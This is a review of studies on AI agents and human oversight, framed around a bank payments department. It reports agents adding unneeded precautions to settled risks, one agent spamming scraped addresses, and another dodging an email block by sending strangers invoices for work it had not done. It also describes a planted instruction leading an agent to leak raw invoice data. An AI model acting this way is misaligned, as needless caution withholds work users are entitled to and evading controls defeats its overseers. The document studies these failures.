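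Shu and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that safety has to come from the gates and from human review. When they removed 80–98% of the data, the data gate stopped all 57 interventions that the system would otherwise have made. On intact data, adding the final safety gate lowered Opus 4.7's false-intervention rate only from 44.8% to 43.7%. The published confidence formula is also hard to reconcile with the results. If its logarithm is natural, confidence can't exceed 0.59 even with perfect data and a one-week forecast, so a threshold of 0.6 should have blocked every intervention. Yet the gated system intervened in 16 of the 29 weeks.

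### Guarding against risks that are already settled

An agent can also waste effort on a danger that someone has already dealt with. For example, a payments agent might hold a transfer for a fraud check that another department has already finished. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents for this behaviour with 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single fact, which settles how to treat a risk in one version and is missing or reversed in the other. The fact never tells the agent what to do, so an instruction might say "this is the final version", but not "do not add checks".

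Eight models attempted every task three times, for 9,600 runs in all. A language model judged whether each run contained an unnecessary precaution, and agreed with human experts on 96.5% of a held-out sample.

| What the fact establishes | Example | Runs with the precaution, fact missing | Runs with the precaution, fact present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure can't happen | The data can be regenerated | 39.2% | 30.2% |
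| Someone else handles the risk | An automatic system runs the tests | 21.8% | 20.9% |
| The user has set a limit | A stated number of test runs | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | A decision to delete something | 54.0% | 19.3% |

The agents responded strongly when users stated a limit or a decision, and hardly at all when someone else was handling the risk. Luo and colleagues connect this with research on human risk management, which finds that efforts to reduce a risk have no stopping point unless someone sets one. A simpler explanation may be that limits and decisions appeared in the user's instructions, while most of the other facts were in the project's files, where agents may give them less weight. Either way, a bank would do better to tell its agent directly that a check is complete than to leave a note in the file.

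When the settling fact was present, the share of runs with unnecessary precautions ranged from 11.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5. The four OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, fell between 18.2% and 25.5%. Models that completed more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal the problem, because 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution still completed the task. However, twenty developers who rated a sample of completed runs would have accepted only 38% of those with unnecessary precautions without changes, compared with 78% of those without such precautions.

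Sonnet 4.6's low rate may not reflect better judgement, because it took the precaution in only 30.0% of runs even when the fact that would have settled the matter was missing, compared with 78.7% for Opus 5. The benchmark doesn't measure the consequences of omitting a necessary precaution, which in a payments department could easily cost more than a few redundant checks. Luo and colleagues' tests predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models in the tests of consistency and office work that follow.

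### Right once or right every time

An agent that handles one payment correctly may later get the same kind of payment wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. They asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row.

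| Model | Right on one try | Right on all sixteen | Expected if every answer had the same, independent chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

All four models do better on the strict test than the last column predicts, because their errors are concentrated on particular questions. This also makes asking again less useful for catching mistakes. Given four tries at a question, GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one right 97.9% of the time, barely more than with a single try.

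A second model may not be an independent check on the first. In one group of spatial-reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant, while few failed the other three. If a bank had one model review another's payments, both could miss the same fraud.

These error rates don't apply to payments, because the test includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People also made errors on the original questions, answering 90.8% correctly. The test covers only single answers given without tools, so it can't show how one error leads to others in a long task. But it includes current models, and it shows how far an average score can be from the reliability an operation needs. When Gemini 4 Carbon used less reasoning on each question, its score on the strict test fell from 80.5%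 to 63.1%.

Occasional errors would matter less if the agent flagged its doubtful answers for an officer. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. If a payments agent behaved like the OpenAI models and referred only the cases where it expressed doubt, the officer would not see about 93% of its errors. These figures don't fully test calibration, because the researchers didn't check how often the models also expressed doubt about correct answers. If a model expressed doubt about every answer, the officer couldn't use that doubt to find the errors.

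### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's tasks and judged the results by the standard it applies to people. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

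Hong (2026) later ran the test on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested, including those two, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. But GPT-6.2 Astra led by almost 19 points on Kelly and colleagues' strict test, so a bank can't assume that the most consistent model will also do the best work.

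None of Epoch's tasks was risk management, but Hong observed that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias would be a poor judge of when to hand a case to an officer.

### Running a small business

Running a business combines many of these decisions, and the bank balance provides a score. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business roles, has models run a simulated vending-machine company for a year in *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200.

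Agents have done much worse with real money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which each agent was given $300, a computer and 72 hours, and told to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it sent invoices instead, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The agents had a goal but no stated risk appetite, and Qwen 3.8 worked around the email block, which was a control on its behaviour.

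Customers can also exploit an agent. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked one into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A caller who pretends to be a detective would likewise be trying to talk a payments agent into giving away money, but in larger amounts.

The newest trial is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and all 15 businesses lost money. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

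| Model | Sales, five businesses together | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

In a 77-hour test in which each agent started with $1,000, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything because it spent the least. Fable 5.2 found eleven buyers but ranked lower, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten both. The ranking counted advertising spending in full as a loss but ignored any customers it might bring after the test ended, so it rewarded caution whether or not the caution was wise. A bank that judged a payments agent only by its fraud losses would have the same problem, because the agent could get a perfect score by holding every transfer.

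## Experiments on people who supervise automated decisions

Most designs rely on a person to notice an agent's mistakes. Under the review rule, whether this review is worth paying for depends largely on the share of errors the person catches. Researchers measure this share by putting deliberate mistakes into a system's output and counting how many the reviewers find. In recent experiments it has ranged from 9% to 76%, depending partly on what the reviewers could see and what had happened a few minutes earlier.

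### Less practice and harder moments

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work first and leave operators the situations that nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be emergencies. Operators used to build their skill through the routine work, so they now have less practice when they need to handle an emergency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, arguing that it becomes harder for a person to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable.

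In a laboratory experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), volunteers made navigation decisions with a computer aid that later failed. After the failure, people who had only watched the aid decide took longer to make decisions than people who had been deciding all along, apparently because they understood the situation less well. The effect was smaller for volunteers who had shared the decisions with the aid. A payments officer who has spent the afternoon watching an agent would probably also be slow to take over if it failed.

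People who review single decisions must instead be able to tell good advice from bad. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether defendants would break the conditions of their release before trial. Workers who saw a computer's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone, and they couldn't tell when the score was accurate. The score also pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones.

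### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

Green and Chen's result was typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap in average performance divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

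| Person and AI together, compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create something, such as a text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
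| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One of the experiments illustrates the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person had the final say.

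On these figures, a bank whose agent already outperforms its officers would usually get worse decisions by giving an officer the final say. But most of the measures leave out what each mistake costs, so an officer who makes the decisions less accurate may still save the bank money. Comparing the human-agent pair with whichever partner happened to score higher also slightly overstates that partner's performance when the two perform similarly.

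*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the researchers' earlier review for generative AI, and found 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow that second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong, though the close match with their earlier review is reassuring.

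### Professionals who get wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output that one's own checking would have shown to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

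Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

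In the largest experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, so the choice of system reduced bias where human oversight did not. Overseers may find discrimination especially hard to catch because each rejected loan can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many files.

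Some groups resist bad AI advice better than others. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one less than half as often as members of the public did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experienced pathologists relied less on AI suggestions than their junior colleagues, though according to the paper they may also have ignored good advice. Time pressure made everyone's final judgement follow the AI more closely, which is a bad sign for decisions made shortly before closing time.

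### Checking an agent's finished work

A language-model agent may hand over the result of a long piece of work rather than a single answer, such as a rating on a mammogram. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic programming skills who each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

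Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed, so asking reviewers how sure they were would have revealed little. Time spent was much more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they found the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers fits the meta-analysis, in which people added most where they were good at the task themselves.

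### Approving an agent's next step

Many agents stop before a risky action and ask for approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, point out that such a request can look harmless on its own. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

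They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
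| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

More information helped a great deal. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference between the last two rows is 7.9 points with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 19.7, which includes zero. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, both screens let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

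Reviewers with the better screen catch far more errors, but the cost of their refusals of honest payments offsets much of the gain. With the costs used earlier for the review rule (€10,000 for an agent's error, €50 for a review and €2,000 for a wrongful override), reviewers who behaved like those in the last row would be worth their cost only if the agent were wrong more than about 4.2% of the time. With the short description, the figure is 4.6%. Reviewers would presumably refuse less often if they knew that unsafe requests were rare, but they might then also approve more of the unsafe ones.

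### When the requests keep coming

People who use agents every day spend less than half a minute on each request. Of the 16 users in the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. Drawing on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took more work.

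An obvious response is to ask people for approval less often. Ting Yan tested two ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). Each person supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let 8 harmless actions through and passed the other 10 to the person, including all 7 that overstepped. The third group first set their own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

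| Who decided | Requests per person | Overstepping actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 60% |

Fewer requests did not lead to closer attention. The third group's blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group's after adjustment (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Few overstepping actions went ahead because of the third group's rules alone. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead. Perhaps an action that comes up under a person's own rule seems to them to have been checked already. People in all three groups felt about equally in control.

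Yan added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the overstepping was also fairly benign. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. But 35% also let the assistant read private messages, and participants in the first group spent only about eight seconds on each request.

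A payments officer handles eighteen requests in a quiet hour. None of these experiments varied only the number of requests, so they don't show how quickly attention declines as requests accumulate.

### Remedies that work and remedies that reassure

The most direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the agent's decision, a form of *cognitive forcing*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises the research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. However, it also means doing the work twice, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) adds that compulsory checking can become a formality, or make people more committed to a mistaken first view. For example, an officer who has already written down "honest" may defend that answer even when the agent has correctly detected fraud.

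Evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but the researchers treat this as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways too. *Trusting the Tool* may explain the disagreement by pointing out that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task from scratch. An officer can easily check "This invoice has a different bank account from the last eleven", whereas "The payment is consistent with the customer's business" is harder to check and may simply make the officer feel better about approving.

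*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a screen for supervising agents that browse the web. It lists the requirements of a task, marks each as met or not, and links it to the evidence. Twelve employees of a technology company judged the agent's answers using either this screen or the ordinary record of the agent's steps. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new screen and 35 of 48 without it, a difference too small to mean anything. They were more confident with the new screen, and the increase was largest when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The screen relied on the agent's own account of its work, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete also got a green tick.

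Hossain and colleagues avoided this by taking their evidence from a separate recorder and leaving out any verdict. Their reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better when they saw the consequence stated than when they saw the log, though this difference could also be due to chance.

Confidence scores also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a later trial found a benefit from giving doctors more information about the AI's reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval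 1.4 to 13.9). The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the doctors were getting a second opinion on the case, not just the first system's confidence in its own answer. The models may have found the errors easily because people had planted them. If an error came from a weakness that several models share, as in Kelly and colleagues' spatial-reasoning questions, the models could well miss it and the light would be green.

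Researchers have tested accountability less with modern AI, although Bengio and colleagues list it as a factor in automation bias. In an older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias. A bank that wants its officers to catch errors should therefore probably judge them on the errors they let through rather than on how fast they clear the queue.

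Planted test cases, which looked cheap in the incentive models, have only indirect support from experiments. The nearest evidence comes from the visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one (40% and 39%). If the pattern is real, a planted error makes people more alert for only a few minutes, so a bank would need to plant many.

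The effect of telling people what they missed may last longer. Halfway through the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed.

Another approach is to give people a separate part of the job instead of asking them to check everything. The 2024 meta-analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, and the result was positive but very uncertain (g = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI divided the work, and this time the association was statistically significant. This finding fits the mathematical case for deferring to officers only on the payments they know best.

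### How a payments department differs

The people in many of these studies had little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted experiments by who took part, and found that five of the nine with evidence of automation bias used online workers on subjects they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others used experts on tasks from their own work and found a much weaker effect. All four studies that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks. An officer who might lose a bonus over a €240,000 transfer could therefore do better than the volunteers did. However, the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task and still did badly, although they were reading for an experiment, with no patient waiting for the result.

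The sessions were also short, lasting about 11 minutes in Yan's experiment and about 20 in the one by Hossain and colleagues. Neither experiment could detect the boredom that builds up over a working week or the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in a real operation. They affected 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten, and half of the approval requests and medical cases. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, and the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one but 30% when only 1% did. An agent that is wrong 0.4% of the time would give the payments officer about 249 correct decisions between errors. In the coding study, a single correct task lowered the catch rate to 9%.

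## Field data on human overrides and divided decisions

Courts, child-welfare offices, shops and lenders have let professionals override automated systems in daily use. Unlike most experiments, their records show how people behave when the errors and consequences are real. But the records contain only the outcome of the option someone chose, and judging an override also requires knowing what the other option would have led to.

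### Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail decisions illustrate the problem. After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail, and in many courts the judge also sees an algorithm's risk score. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court learns whether that person misses a hearing or is arrested again, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done.

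A researcher testing the algorithm has to account for detained defendants as well as released ones. If judges can spot the riskier people among those with low scores, the ones they release will be safer than the ones they detain. Testing the algorithm only on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of releasing everyone with a low score.

Researchers can get round this in the many courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, because strict and lenient judges there see similar defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their behaviour was on record. They simulated having an algorithm detain the riskiest of these until the release rate matched that of stricter judges, then compared the results. In one of their simulations, the algorithm cut crime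 by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had not seen this algorithm's predictions, so the study measures how much they could gain from it but not how well they would overrule it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, extended the idea to judges who had an algorithm's advice. Suppose three judges with similar caseloads release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants below a certain risk score, and 12%, 14% and 16% of the people they release then misbehave. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% if the court followed the algorithm and released everyone below that score. The estimate assumes the trend stays linear, but the extrapolation is short because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants. Other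 methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cut-off scores to compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who is just more lenient than the algorithm's designers would perform as well as the algorithm in this comparison, and only a judge who ranks defendants differently can do better or worse.

### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

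Judges often ignore the risk scores they are given. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. This doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because they might have known things the score left out.

Angelova and colleagues studied judges' overrides of an algorithm that recommended release or detention, using 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The 62 judges overruled the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, 54% of those where it recommended detention, and 18% overall. These overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates.

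About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their exceptions at random.

The data aren't good enough for a court to let only those six or so judges overrule the algorithm. The researchers could estimate the share of skilled judges, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases and 110 overrides per judge. Credentials don't help much either, because the two groups were alike in demographics, politics and years of experience, although the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A bank with a few dozen payments officers would probably have the same trouble, especially as fraud is rarer than missed court dates.

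Both groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, but the skilled judges used information it lacked. The researchers then built a second algorithm, a model of the judge, to predict the judges' release decisions from the facts the first one used. Models of experts usually outperform the experts themselves, and this held for the weaker judges, but the skilled judges outperformed their models.

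In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The algorithm used none of these factors. The other judges also reacted more strongly than the skilled judges after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in outcomes.

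The judges may have had aims besides preventing misconduct, which would make some of these "errors" deliberate. But the law allows them only that one aim, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at violent crime or at particular groups of defendants. A more serious limit on applying the findings elsewhere is that the judges had little information, whereas the payments officer can at least phone the customer. The judges generally decided from a written report, which already contained the algorithm's inputs, before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

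Pressure also changes how judges treat advice, and not always for the better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Accountability reduced automation bias in the laboratory, but these judges were accountable to voters, who notice a released defendant's crime more readily than an unnecessary detention. A recommendation can also influence judges independently of the prediction behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice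 risks less blame.

### Child-welfare scores that were wrong

The bail algorithm was working as intended, and its errors were mostly ordinary prediction errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in a child-welfare tool let researchers see what people do when a system is broken. The tool scores each call to the county's hotline from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to send someone to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home scores 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

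For a time after its launch in 2016, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs. For instance, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the score left out some facts about a family. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen.

Staff took the tool into account but didn't follow it blindly. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have scored 18 or more on the recalculated scale, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap in investigation rates between correct and mistaken flags was larger than nine points.

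The staff did better when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Missing outcomes limit this comparison too, because nobody visited the families whose calls the staff dropped.

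De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of this to the information the staff had. They had heard the call, and they could still see the correct facts in the county's records even when the tool had read zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits would do as well.

De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss whether the staff could have detected the tool's fault if they had been shown its inputs, which suggests that the staff corrected individual cases without realising the tool was faulty. Even when individual overrides are good, a fault in the system can go unnoticed if nobody reviews them together.

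### Shops and lenders

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report on an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products, probably because a new part has little sales history for the tool to use, whereas ten years of sales data contain most of what a merchant knows.

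Lenders show a similar pattern. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that let their customers pay later. (Costello sits on the company's advisory board.) The researchers randomly gave half of 428 client firms a slider for adjusting the recommended credit limits. Firms with the slider departed from the recommendations more, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other firms' customers.

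That benefit came entirely from very opaque customers, private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no measurable difference to credit risk for listed companies, or even for private ones with a social media page. When several suppliers competed for a customer, the firms with the slider took on worse risks but also won more orders. That would look like a mistake if only late payments were counted, but it may have been a sensible decision about how much risk to accept.

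Evidence on car loans goes against giving people the difficult cases. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans approved by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but on riskier and more complex ones the human results got much worse while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. Ivanov advises keeping people in or on the loop for complex, uncertain decisions, which in this experiment would have assigned them the loans they handled worst.

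Difficulty and private knowledge are easy to confuse because they often occur together. A complex car loan is hard for everyone, and the human underwriter may have only the same file as the machine, whereas a supplier who has dealt with a secretive family firm for ten years knows things about it that no database contains. Private knowledge also mattered in small-business lending. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when the decision used more soft information, such as an impression of the owner that is hard to enter as a number, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

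Even so, private information helps only if people use it well, and the weaker bail judges used it badly. Someone who overrules a system needs a fact that the system lacks and that predicts the outcome, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. An officer who has read the same file as the agent and has a bad feeling about it probably lacks such a fact.

Some people may not use what they know unless prompted. Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This is consistent with the bail results, because an officer can question a recommendation and then accept it.

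### Dividing the work in breast screening

An override lets two parties decide the same case. Each party can instead do a different part of the job, an arrangement Sweden tested on a large scale in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss it and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* explains.

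*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. In the AI-supported group, the software first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

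| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the reading workload fell by 44.2%. Reading every examination twice takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women. A 44.2% reduction leaves about 1,120, so almost nine in ten examinations must have had only one reader.

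The AI therefore determined how much human attention each woman's images got, which is the same decision as choosing which transfers an officer should review. At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists decided whom to recall, so the AI couldn't clear or recall a woman by itself. AJMC reports Gommers as saying that the results may justify using AI to relieve pressure on radiologists, but not removing the last human reader, which the trial didn't test.

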